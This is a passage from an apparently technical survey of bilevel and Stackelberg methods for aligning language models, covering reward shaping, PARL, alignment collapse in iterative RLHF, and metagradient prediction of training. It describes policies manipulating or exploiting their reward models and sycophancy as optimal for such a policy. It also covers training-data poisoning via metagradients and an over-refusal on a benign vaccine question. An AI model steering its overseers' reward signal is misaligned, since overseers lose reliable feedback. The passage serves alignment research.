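An overseer that can calculate how a model will respond to a reward can choose one without trying each out. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this calculation for a common training objective. The leader provides the reward model, which scores responses, and the follower is a language model that maximises its average score minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers include it to keep the model's writing fluent and stop it from exploiting errors in the reward model.

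For a given prompt, let ρ₀(y) be the original probability of response y and ρ(y) its new probability. The follower maximises

Σ ρ(y) r(y) − β Σ ρ(y) log[ρ(y)/ρ₀(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, the follower can't gain by moving a little probability from one response to another. The derivative with respect to ρ(y), which is r(y) − β log[ρ(y)/ρ₀(y)] − β, must therefore be the same for every response. Solving for ρ(y) gives

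ρ(y) = ρ₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The leader can thus predict the fully trained policy from the original model and the reward.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model initially answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the first at 1 and the second at 2, and β is 1. If the leader uses these values as the reward, the neutral response becomes 23% likely and the user's average utility is 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 instead make the neutral response 69% likely and raise the average utility to 1.69. The best training reward differs from the user's true preference because the leader has to compensate for the model's tendency to stay close to its original behavior.

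This comparison leaves the KL penalty out of the leader's objective. The exaggerated reward raises the KL divergence from 0.07 to 1.00, so if the penalty measured real harm to the user, the net result would fall from 1.16 to 0.69. Exaggeration helps only if the penalty is stricter than the user needs. Wang and colleagues limit the departure in another way, by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and a maximum B.

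To find the best reward within that range, they work out how the user's average utility changes when the leader raises the reward for a single response:

(1/β) ρ(y) [u(y) − average utility under ρ],

where u(y) is the user's utility. Raising the reward helps if the response is better than the trained model's average and hurts if it is worse. The best reward is therefore B for every response above a threshold and 0 for every response below it, and the threshold equals the average utility that the model will reach after responding to this very reward.

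Suppose a model has three possible responses with utilities 0, 2 and 3 and original probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%. With β = 1 and B = 2, the leader could choose among these rewards.

| Rewards for the bad, good and best responses | Resulting probabilities | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.33, 2 (true preference, scaled to fit) | 26%, 58%, 16% | 1.64 |
| 0, 0, 2 (only the best) | 45%, 27%, 28% | 1.37 |
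| 0, 2, 2 (threshold) | 17%, 73%, 10% | 1.77 |

The threshold reward works best, even though it makes the best response less likely than the scaled preference does. The best response is rare in the original model, so the leader gains more by making the good response common. The threshold reward doesn't show which of these two responses the user prefers, so anyone who read it as a statement of the user's values would be misled.

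In practice, the leader samples responses from the original model and scores them with a reward model trained on human preferences. It then tries different values for the threshold, each time multiplying the weight of the responses that score above it by exp(B/β) to match the weight they will have once the model has adapted to the reward. A hard threshold is sensitive to small scoring errors, so Wang and colleagues mostly use a smooth curve that rises from 0 to B around the threshold.

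### Results without weight training

Wang and colleagues tested the rewards by steering models as they generated text, without changing the models' weights. In ARGS, one of the two steering methods they used, a reward model scores the ten most likely next tokens, and the program picks the token with the best combination of score and original probability. The table gives the average score the original reward model assigned to the finished responses on two sets of prompts, HH-RLHF and SHP.

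| Model and prompts | No steering | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

Shaping helped every time, though steering with the original reward produced most of the gain. Wang and colleagues tuned the strength of the reward for the unshaped method and then kept it fixed, so the baseline was not artificially weak. Shaping also raised the score of a 27-billion-parameter model from −6.80 to −6.31.

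Wang and colleagues tested the value of anticipating how the model will change by replacing their threshold with the average score of the original model's responses, which ignores that change. On the SHP prompts with Qwen3-8B, the replacement lowered the score from 3.40 to 3.30 with ARGS and from 3.37 to 3.18 with controlled decoding, the second steering method. Anticipating the change therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement over the original reward in both cases.

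A higher score could still come from exploiting the reward model. When Wang and colleagues strengthened an unbounded reward too much, scores rose, but GPT-4 judged the responses at least as good as the unsteered model's in less than 40% of comparisons. With shaped rewards, GPT-4 judged the responses at least as good as the unshaped method's in 59% to 75% of comparisons. Because ties count in favour of shaping, two equally good methods would both score above 50%, so the lower figures are weak evidence of an improvement.

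Wang and colleagues leave using shaped rewards to train a model's weights to future work. Their formula describes a follower that has reached its optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. The formula also leaves out the order of the problems and the size of the training steps, both of which mattered in Deng and colleagues' programming experiments.

### PARL and later methods

Most training problems have no such formula. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) proposed *PARL*, a more general method for learning a reward from human preferences. The usual procedure trains a policy, asks people to compare pairs of its attempts, and fits the reward to their answers. It treats those attempts as fixed data, although a different reward would have produced a different policy and therefore different attempts. PARL accounts for this dependence by differentiating through the trained policy,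 using the derivative of a settled response described in the first section.

Computing that derivative requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a policy with seven billion parameters. As with LOLA, software can avoid writing out the matrix, but noise remains a problem and approximating the inverse takes a lot of extra computation. Wang and colleagues consider the method impractical for language models.

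Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. Simulated teachers with human-like flaws, such as occasional mistakes, compared the robots' attempts. PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods and performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. In the door task, it succeeded at a point in training when PEBBLE, one of the earlier methods, was still failing.

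A weakness of PARL's objective for human preferences is that it measures how well the reward predicts the teacher's choices between the policy's attempts, which can differ from how good the attempts are. The teacher's choices are easy to predict when a policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails badly, but close to random when it always performs equally well. Differentiating through the policy therefore gives the overseer some incentive to choose a reward that makes behaviour easy to judge. The robot results, measured by the true reward, suggest that this did little harm in those tasks.

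Later methods avoid second derivatives. Shen, Yang and Chen (2025) developed one for reinforcement learning that replaces the requirement of a best response with a penalty. In the notation of the first section, the overseer chooses r and θ together to maximise

W(θ) − λ[max over θ′ of U(θ′, r) − U(θ, r)].

The bracketed term is the reward that policy θ loses compared with the best policy under r, and a large λ keeps this loss small. The overseer in effect trains two policies, one that only maximises the reward and one that also gives slight weight to the overseer's aim. It then raises the reward for whatever the second policy does more often than the first. For the follower in Wang and colleagues' model, when λ is large, this gives the same rule as before, which is to raise the reward for responses that are better than the current average.

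The guarantees for these methods depend on how the follower learns. Chakraborty and colleagues assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which roughly means that the follower's reward has no flat regions except at its maximum, and argue that common types of policy satisfy it. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, say that the condition generally fails in reinforcement learning. They restore it by giving the follower a bonus for acting randomly, then gradually remove the bonus so that the follower ends up solving the original problem. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) also uses such a bonus, because the bonus gives the best policy an exact formula that eliminates the second derivatives.

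In theory, removing the bonus can require many more samples. Halving the permitted error in Zeng and colleagues' method multiplies the bound on the number of samples by 8 if the bonus stays fixed, and by 1,024 if it fades away. Even then, the method is only guaranteed to approach a point where small changes to the reward don't help. In tests on a grid-world task and on a small language model that learned to write happy tweets, it found better solutions than comparable methods, and fading the bonus generally worked better than keeping it.

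## Training experiments in which the reward model also learns

A reward model's scores become less reliable as training moves the policy towards outputs unlike the ones people compared. Developers therefore often collect new comparisons using the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. The reward model, which is the overseer here, then also learns, from data the policy helps generate.

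*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats this loop as a Stackelberg game in which the policy leads and the reward model follows, the reverse of their roles in PARL. The policy leads if the reward model retrains almost to convergence between policy updates, for the same reason that the slower side led in the spam-filter example. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy that anticipated the retraining would be better aligned.

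### The parameter-steering term

Let J(θ, φ) be the average reward that policy θ earns from a reward model with parameters φ, minus the usual penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Write φ*(θ) for the reward model's parameters after retraining on that policy's outputs. The leader's objective is then J(θ, φ*(θ)), and its total gradient is

∇θ J + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇φ J.

Standard training follows only ∇θ J, the ordinary policy gradient. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest of the expression the parameter-steering gradient. It combines the policy's effect on the retrained reward model with the reward model's effect on the policy's reward.

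They rewrite this gradient using influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an output y on which the reward model has loss ℓ(y), the influence is

I(y) = −H⁻¹ ∇φ ℓ(y),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's whole training loss. If the policy writes y more often, y makes up more of the next training set, and the reward model's parameters move in the direction I(y). Let ḡ be the gradient of the reward with respect to φ, averaged over the policy's outputs. A policy that anticipates retraining should then maximise

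r(y) + ḡ · I(y)

instead of r(y). The added term is the change in the average score of everything the policy writes that would come from writing y more often.

### How ignoring the term can lead to collapse

A policy that ignores this term can undergo what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. It moves towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly, and retraining on those outputs does not bring it back.

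One of their simulations, reduced to a single dimension, shows how this can happen. Suppose an output is a number y whose true value to people is U(y) = 10 exp(−0.3(y − 2)²), which peaks at 10 when y is 2. (Earlier formulas used U for the policy's own reward.) The reward model has one weight, w, and scores each output wy. The policy maximizes this score minus a penalty of 0.1y² for large outputs, so if it treats w as fixed, it chooses y = 5w. After each choice, retraining moves w slightly to bring the score closer to the true value.

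| Policy's output | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| 2.00 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| 3.00 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 3.96 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The policy passes the best output before stopping at 3.96. At y = 2 the score is far too low, so retraining raises w, and the policy then produces a larger output. At 3.96 the score equals the true value, which is only 3.1. The reward model still scores larger outputs higher, because a straight line can't represent a peak.

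Full retraining would eventually give any output the policy settled on a score equal to its true value. A policy that anticipated this would maximise U(y) − 0.1y², choose y = 1.94 and get a true value of 9.99. Gauthier and colleagues mostly describe collapse as the policy exploiting outputs that the reward model overrates. In this example the reward model never overrates the policy's current output, so collapse can also happen without overrating.

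### When foresight corrects the reward model

The leader's objective is still the learned reward, not the true value. Foresight helps in the example because retraining makes the two equal. More generally, suppose the reward model is fully retrained on accurate numerical ratings of the current policy's outputs, minimises squared error, and can add an adjustable constant to every score. Its average error is then zero, because otherwise a different constant would reduce the loss. The policy's average reward therefore equals the average true value of its outputs, even if many individual scores are wrong. The steering term is −(r(y) − U(y)), so the policy in effect maximises U(y).

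This result can fail when the reward model learns from comparisons, which show only differences between scores. Suppose the model scores each answer by multiplying its word count by a weight, and people compare each answer with a 10-word reference answer. They prefer an 11-word answer to the reference 73% of the time and a 20-word answer 88% of the time. In the standard model of comparisons, these rates correspond to score differences of 1 and 2.

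If the policy writes the 11-word answer, retraining attributes a difference of 1 to a single extra word, so the weight becomes 1 and the answer scores 11. If the policy writes the 20-word answer, the weight becomes 0.2 and the answer scores 4. A policy with foresight would choose the 11-word answer, which people like less, because it makes the reward model give higher scores. Gauthier and colleagues' version for comparisons has this problem because their leader maximises its own score. Maximising the margin over the reference would avoid the problem in this example.

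Foresight also can't correct errors in the human judgements used for retraining. If people consistently overrate confident but false answers, the retrained reward model will too, and a policy that anticipates the retraining has no incentive to avoid such answers.

The policy may even be able to choose which judgements the reward model learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to value. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it does best by asking the mother, in effect choosing its own reward. But if the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that the child can't change. The paper calls a learning process uninfluenceable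 if the reward depends only on such facts. Foresight is safe in this case, because the policy can't gain by changing what the overseer learns.

A naive policy has no incentive to manipulate its reward model, but adding foresight can create one. *Performative Prediction* (2023) makes a similar distinction for predictive models that change the data they will later face. Such a model can improve its results by predicting the current data better or by steering the data towards something easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated content recommendation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* and found that adding an outer loop of learning could lead an algorithm to improve its performance by changing its own inputs.

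Gauthier and colleagues describe the ideal policy as "naturally self-correcting", but they also note that the steering term gives a bonus to outputs that push the reward model towards overestimating them. They call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model this way. Whether foresight is helpful or manipulative therefore depends on how the reward model learns and whose judgements it learns from.

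### A correction for single outputs

As with PARL, the matrix inverse makes the exact steering term impractical for large models. Gauthier and colleagues simplify the term by leaving out H and replacing the average gradient ḡ with the gradient of the output's own score. They call training with either the exact or a simplified term foresighted policy optimisation. With squared error, the simplified correction is

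−(r(y) − U(y)) ‖∇r(y)‖².

Suppose the reward model scores an answer by multiplying one of its features by a weight of 2.5. If the feature equals 2, the score is 5, but suppose the answer's true value is 2. The score is 3 too high and its gradient with respect to the weight is 2, so the correction is −3 × 2² = −12. One retraining step of size 0.01 on this answer would lower the weight to 2.44 and the score to 4.88. The score would fall by 0.12, which is the size of the correction multiplied by the step size.

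The policy multiplies the correction by a coefficient γ and adds the result to the score. The answer's score falls from 5 to 3.8 with γ = 0.1, to the true value of 2 with γ = 0.25, and to −7 with γ = 1. The right γ depends on the size of the gradient, which differs between outputs, so a single coefficient will correct some outputs too much and others too little.

The simplified correction accounts only for how an output would change its own score, not the scores of the policy's other outputs. With numerical ratings, it always penalises overrated outputs and favours underrated ones. This makes it safer than rewarding every useful influence on the reward model, but also closer to a penalty for known errors than to true foresight.

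Developers usually don't know U, the true value, so Gauthier and colleagues propose a lookahead version that compares the reward model's scores before and after an update. In the example, the score fell by 0.12, which suggests that the answer was overrated. The estimate is exact only when the reward model takes a small training step on that same answer. In practice, the reward model has just trained on other outputs, and the method assumes that its scores for new ones also moved in the right direction.

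### Better reward models also prevent collapse

Gauthier and colleagues tested the simplified correction in a simulation where each output was ten numbers. An output's true value peaked at 10, when two of its numbers were 2.5 and the rest were zero. The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps, and the reward model then trained on the 50 most recent outputs, five of them new.

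Under standard training, the policy first improved and then drifted away from the best output. With the correction, it came close to the best output, and the results were similar across five random seeds. However, the correction included the true value function, which standard training didn't use, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of anticipating retraining from the benefit of having that function.

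Improving the reward model also made standard training work much better. Widening its hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, even without foresight. Keeping every past output in the reward model's training data also let the policy approach the best output, but increasing the number of stored outputs from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. A reward model with enough capacity and data can learn where the peak is, so the policy no longer needs to anticipate the reward model's mistakes.

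Retraining the reward model without predicting how the policy will learn has also worked in small language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, a much smaller reward model, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They got the best results when, in each round, they trained the smaller reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from its original weights. The gap between the learned reward and the judge's scores narrowed over the rounds, although the improvement slowed after the third.

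Policies that continued from their previous weights were harder to correct once they had exploited the reward model. In one set of runs, the policy exploited it again in the second round, and its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting the policy avoids carrying this behaviour into the next round, but discards useful learning. Wolf and colleagues still found some exploitation after four rounds with every method, but keeping old data and restarting the policy are much simpler defences than estimating how the policy will influence its reward model.

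### A test on Llama

Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters, for 500 iterations. Each iteration had three steps:

1. The policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original Llama wrote a reference answer.
2. The program chose one of the eight answers, either by the reward model's score alone or by the score plus a correction.
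3. The policy trained to make the chosen answer more likely, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that answer and the reference.

They then compared the trained models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers without being told which model had written them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
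|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead correction, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Correction using true preferences, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The "true preferences" came from the frozen Llama, which rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the text, so they favor what the original model would have been likely to write. The correction that used them may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, which the usual KL penalty also does. The correction also used the frozen Llama's ratings of all eight candidates before choosing one, whereas standard training used only the chosen answer's rating, to train the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues didn't test a policy that chose the answer with the highest true rating.

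The judge's instructions to punish confident falsehoods may also have favoured this correction, because the corrected model sometimes declined to answer. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, it replied that it couldn't provide information, whereas the model with standard training correctly answered that none do.

The lookahead correction is a fairer test because it didn't use true preferences to choose answers. Its estimates of whether the reward model was overconfident had the right sign about 93% of the time, and it changed the chosen answer in 45% of iterations. But its advantage was small, and counting each tie as half a win reduces its win rate from 54.63% to 52.5%. The one-sided p-value was 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Each method also had only one training run, so another run could reverse the result. The comparison leaves out the original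 Llama, so it doesn't show that standard training collapsed.

The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. This was false at all 81 points that Gauthier and colleagues checked in the ten-number simulation. Leaving out H usually changed the direction of the policy update only slightly there, but large models may behave differently. (The next section covers the accuracy of influence estimates in such models.)

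In the Llama experiment, the reward model trained only its final layer, which turns fixed features of an answer into a score. This makes its learning much easier to predict than that of a full network. It also reduced the computation enough for the whole experiment to run in about 10 hours, mostly on a laptop. The results are therefore an early sign that anticipating retraining might help, but they are not evidence that it works for the reward models that companies use.

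### Games in which the follower answers second

Some training methods have a leader and a follower but don't predict learning. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025; ICLR 2026), the leader is a language model that answers a prompt. The follower sees the prompt and the answer, then writes its own. A fixed preference model compares the two answers. The follower trains to write the preferred answer, and the leader trains to write answers that are hard to improve on.

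This gives the leader a clear choice even when people's combined preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 30% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Every answer loses to some other answer, but A loses by the smallest margin, so the leader chooses A and the follower replies with C.

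Pásztor and colleagues first trained a model with half a billion parameters. As scored by the preference model, its leader answers had an average preference of 73% over the original model's answers, and its follower answers had 80%. The follower also improved answers from models trained by other methods. With a model of eight billion parameters, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general chat quality, was 9% for the starting model, 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. On a test of following precise instructions, the starting model scored 67%, the leader 72% and the follower 62%.

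In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use a similar game to look for errors in preference models. They trained five such models on separate sets of prompts and then froze them. The follower tries to write an answer that makes the five models disagree about whether it is better than the leader's, and the leader tries to write answers that keep disagreement low. Higher disagreement went with more errors, as judged by another language model's preferences. The five models' average prediction was wrong on 24% of all held-out comparisons, but on 41% of the tenth with the most disagreement.

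The threshold for high disagreement was set so that 10% of comparisons from the untrained leader and follower exceeded it. After training, 34% did. The share of all comparisons that were both above the threshold and wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. Training therefore makes errors easier to find when writing answers is the main constraint. When human labeling is the main constraint, the untrained pair did better, because about 44% of its high-disagreement comparisons were errors, compared with 30% for the trained pair.

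In both games, the leader anticipates the follower's answer but not how training will change the follower's parameters. Both players learn during training, the follower faster, but the leader's updates are based only on the follower's current behaviour. The preference models don't learn, so neither player can steer them. Formenti and colleagues leave retraining their preference models on the errors to future work.

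## Measurements of how well training can be predicted at scale

An overseer of a large model would have to predict the combined effect of thousands of updates to billions of parameters. Since 2025, researchers have been able to calculate this effect exactly for small changes to the training of models with up to two billion parameters. Their calculations mostly predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it fits some data. Forecasts of how a model will behave after training are much rougher.

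### Differentiating through a training run

Suppose a naive learner takes T gradient steps of size α under a rule r, numbered from 0 to T − 1, and ends at θ_T. Its overseer wants to know how a small change in r would affect the aim W at the end. Changing r alters each step directly, at the rate α ∂²U/∂θ∂r. It also alters the point from which every later step starts. A matrix called a Jacobian,

Jₜ = I + α ∂²U/∂θ²,

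records how the parameters after step t depend on the parameters before it. The full derivative adds up the effects of all the steps, each carried forward to the end of training:

dW/dr = Σₜ ∇W(θ_T)ᵀ J_T₋₁ ⋯ Jₜ₊₁ (α ∂²U/∂θ∂r).

Looking k steps ahead therefore involves a product of up to k − 1 Jacobians, each made of second derivatives. For a billion parameters, one Jacobian has 10¹⁸ entries. As with LOLA, software can avoid writing it out. In this case, it starts from ∇W and works backwards through training one step at a time.

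To work backwards, the overseer needs the training state at every step, in reverse order. With Adam, a common optimiser, each state includes every parameter and two running averages for it. At four bytes per number, one state of a two-billion-parameter model takes up 24 gigabytes, and 1,024 states take up about 25 terabytes. The overseer can instead save a few states and recompute the others by rerunning parts of the training.

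### Shrinking, exploding and chaotic derivatives

The effect of the product of Jacobians is easy to see in a learner with one parameter θ and reward −½(θ − r)², whose best response is θ = r. Each gradient step of size α has Jacobian 1 − α, so the product over k steps is (1 − α)ᵏ, and the derivative of the final θ with respect to r is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

| Step size | Product of 9 Jacobians | Product of 100 Jacobians | Change in θ after 100 steps if r rises by 1 |
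|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |
| 1.9 | −0.39 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.1 | −2.36 | 13,781 | −13,780 |

With the first two step sizes, the effect of the learner's starting point fades and the learner ends up following the rule, although at 1.9 it overshoots on every step. At 2.0 it jumps between two points forever, and the measured effect of the rule alternates between 0 and 2. At 2.1 the learner diverges.

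A large model has directions of very different curvature. Each training step multiplies an early change along a direction by 1 − αh, where α is the step size and h is the curvature. With a step size of 0.1, a change along a direction with curvature 0.01 keeps 90% of its size after 100 steps. If the curvature is 21, the multiplier is −1.1, so the change reverses sign and grows by 10% at each step.

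The one-parameter learner also shows how a derivative's error can grow at first even when the learner converges, as Mehmood and colleagues found. If the learner starts at a distance of 1 from r and the step size α is 0.1, the derivative of θ with respect to α is about 1 after one step, 3.9 after ten and 0.003 after a hundred. These values are all error, because the settled response doesn't depend on α. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) derives bounds on such errors for gradient-based methods on quadratic problems.

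In the table, the derivative explodes only when the learner visibly diverges. With a more complicated reward, it can explode while the learner stays within a normal range. Suppose U(θ) = 1.5θ² − (4/3)θ³, which peaks at 0.75, and θ starts between 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.5, the learner settles at the peak. With a step size of 1, it almost always moves around between 0 and 1 without settling, and the product of Jacobians roughly doubles at each step, reaching about a billion after 30. Two learners that start a millionth apart are usually at unrelated values of θ after about 20 steps.

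*Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021), by Metz and colleagues, describes this kind of chaos in recurrent networks, physics simulations and the training of learned optimisers. The derivative in such a system is accurate only for changes far too small to be useful.

### Looking ahead too briefly

An overseer can avoid long products by looking only a few steps ahead, but it may then pick the wrong rule. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, tuned the step sizes of neural networks by differentiating through training. Even with a 100-step horizon, the method produced step sizes several orders of magnitude too small.

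They explain the bias with a noisy quadratic, which can reproduce it with just two parameters. Suppose the loss is ½x² + 0.005y². The parameter x starts at its best value of 0, but its gradient has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every step, while y starts at 10 and has no noise.

| Step size | Expected loss after 10 steps | Expected loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
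| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

The larger step size makes x fluctuate immediately, while its benefit for y builds up slowly, so it doesn't outperform the smaller one until the 42nd step. The simulated tax planner that looked one update ahead had the same problem.

Short horizons remain common because they take little compute. *FastMix* (2026) adjusts the mix of data sources for a large model by training one small model instead of hundreds and looking one step ahead. The paper acknowledges that this makes the search somewhat greedy. It also reports that some sources matter most early in training and others only after a long time, which can't be seen by looking one step ahead.

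### Exact derivatives for larger models

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made it practical to compute derivatives through a whole training run for much larger models. Its algorithm, REPLAY, divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment to recover the states within it, dividing that segment again if necessary, and works backwards to the first segment.

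REPLAY stores on the order of k logₖ T states and runs the training 1 + logₖ T times. For 1,024 steps, k = 2 requires about 20 stored states and 11 runs, while k = 32 requires about 64 states and 3 runs. In the example above, 64 states would take 1.5 terabytes instead of 25. The reruns must reproduce the original training exactly, so the data order and every other random choice have to stay fixed.

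Engstrom and colleagues could compute exact derivatives, but for standard training routines these were often infinite and generally did not help improve the training. They therefore looked for routines that respond smoothly to small changes in their settings, a property they call metasmoothness. They measure it by training three models, one with the original settings, one with a small change, and one with twice that change. If a parameter ends at 0, 1 and 3 in the three runs, both halves of the change moved it in the same direction; if it ends at 0, 1 and −2, they moved it in opposite directions. The score averages this agreement over all parameters, giving more weight to those that moved further.

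Widening an image classifier's network, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its final output made its response smoother but slightly reduced its accuracy. Smoother training routines were also much easier to optimise with metagradients.

They then improved training setups by repeatedly training a model, computing the metagradient and adjusting the setup. In one test, they chose how often to include each of 270,679 examples when fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters.

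| Training data | Accuracy on general knowledge | Accuracy on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Best earlier selection method | 41.8% | 35.2% |
| Metagradient descent | 42.5% | 36.7% |

The gains were small, and the method showed signs of overfitting to the few samples it was trying to match. Engstrom and colleagues also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so they did not differentiate through updates to all two billion parameters.

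An attacker can use the same calculation. By altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images, Engstrom and colleagues lowered a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. They calculated the alterations for a smooth version of the training, but the altered images also lowered accuracy in the standard version, from 92.8% to 82.6%. So someone who supplies part of a model's training data may be able to steer the model without an exact copy of its training routine.

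In later work, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use metagradients to weight the human comparisons that train a reward model. In some experiments, they spread out the computation by splitting each run into 10 or 20 segments and updating the weights after each one. Segments of only a few steps did much worse, which they suggest may explain some earlier failures. They also learn a general weighting rule from features of the examples that can apply to new data, and they report that weights learned on a small model carry over to much larger ones. With 155,577 comparisons from the public, weighting reduced the loss on expert-checked science, mathematics and coding questions by 15%, to 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that only discarded examples.

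A developer can also use meta-gradients to choose how an agent learns. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) describes learning the learning rule itself from many agents' experience. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), an online summary of the article, one such rule beat every earlier hand-designed rule on Atari games and also worked on unfamiliar benchmarks, including the game NetHack. A second rule, learned in more varied environments, did better still. These scores measure how well the agents played, not how accurately a meta-gradient predicts what a particular agent will learn.

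### Predicting the effect of removing data

Data attribution gives a direct test of prediction. A researcher estimates how a model would differ if some examples had been missing from its training, then retrains it without them and compares. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the estimate with REPLAY. If wᵢ is the weight of example i and f(w) is the trained model's loss on a test question, they predict

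f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂wᵢ,

where f(1) is the loss with every weight equal to 1. Removing an example sets its weight to 0. One metagradient therefore gives a prediction for every possible set of removals.

The researchers repeatedly retrained each model without a random 1% of the data and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, again with LoRA. Earlier approximations managed about 0.25 on the classifier and were no better than guessing on Gemma. The predictions became less accurate when more data was removed, because a linear approximation holds only near the original run.

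These figures also depend on fixing every source of randomness. Ilyas and Engstrom predict how one particular run would have gone. A new run with a different data order could produce a different model. A company can fix the random choices in its own training, but an overseer can't fix them in training done by customers or competitors. To predict the average outcome of a new run, the overseer would have to repeat the whole calculation for several sets of random choices.

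Each test question needs its own metagradient, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed by measuring combinations of questions and reconstructing the individual answers. They tested 500 questions at once on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

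| Metagradient computations for 500 questions | Correlation, image classifier | Correlation, language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact method) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Doing a tenth of the work thus loses more than half of the accuracy. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) describes a different method, which does one compute-heavy calculation in advance and then makes a quick prediction for each deletion, but the paper's experiments use a tiny model called microgpt.

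The older influence approximations, such as TRAK and EK-FAC, are worth using only when there are many questions, because the compute they need hardly grows with the number of questions. For a single question about the image classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom found them 20 to 100 times slower than the exact method and less accurate.

Running the training several times needs no derivatives and lets the overseer see the whole result, including behaviour it hadn't thought to predict, but it can take many runs. *When Losses Align* (2026) puts a typical search over training settings at 50 runs or more, while its own gradient-based method needs only one run, with 44% lower throughput on average. That comparison used small recurrent networks. For an overseer deciding between two or three rules, a few trial runs on a smaller model may still be the better choice if the smaller model learns in the same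 way.

### Forecasting behaviour from training data

Nearly all of these accuracy figures are for predictions of a loss after small changes to the data in an otherwise identical run. An overseer usually wants to predict changes in behaviour, such as whether a model will start to deceive users under a new reward. A loss averages over many outputs, so it may hardly change while a rare and harmful behaviour becomes more common.

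Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, because the policy generates its own training data. A tiny change in its parameters can change one sampled word, then the rest of the answer, and then the next update. The result of training therefore varies less smoothly with the rule. None of the attribution tests included reinforcement learning.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict behaviour directly. They fine-tuned 17 language models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. A forecaster had to estimate in advance the probability that a given dataset would clearly increase a given failure in a given model.

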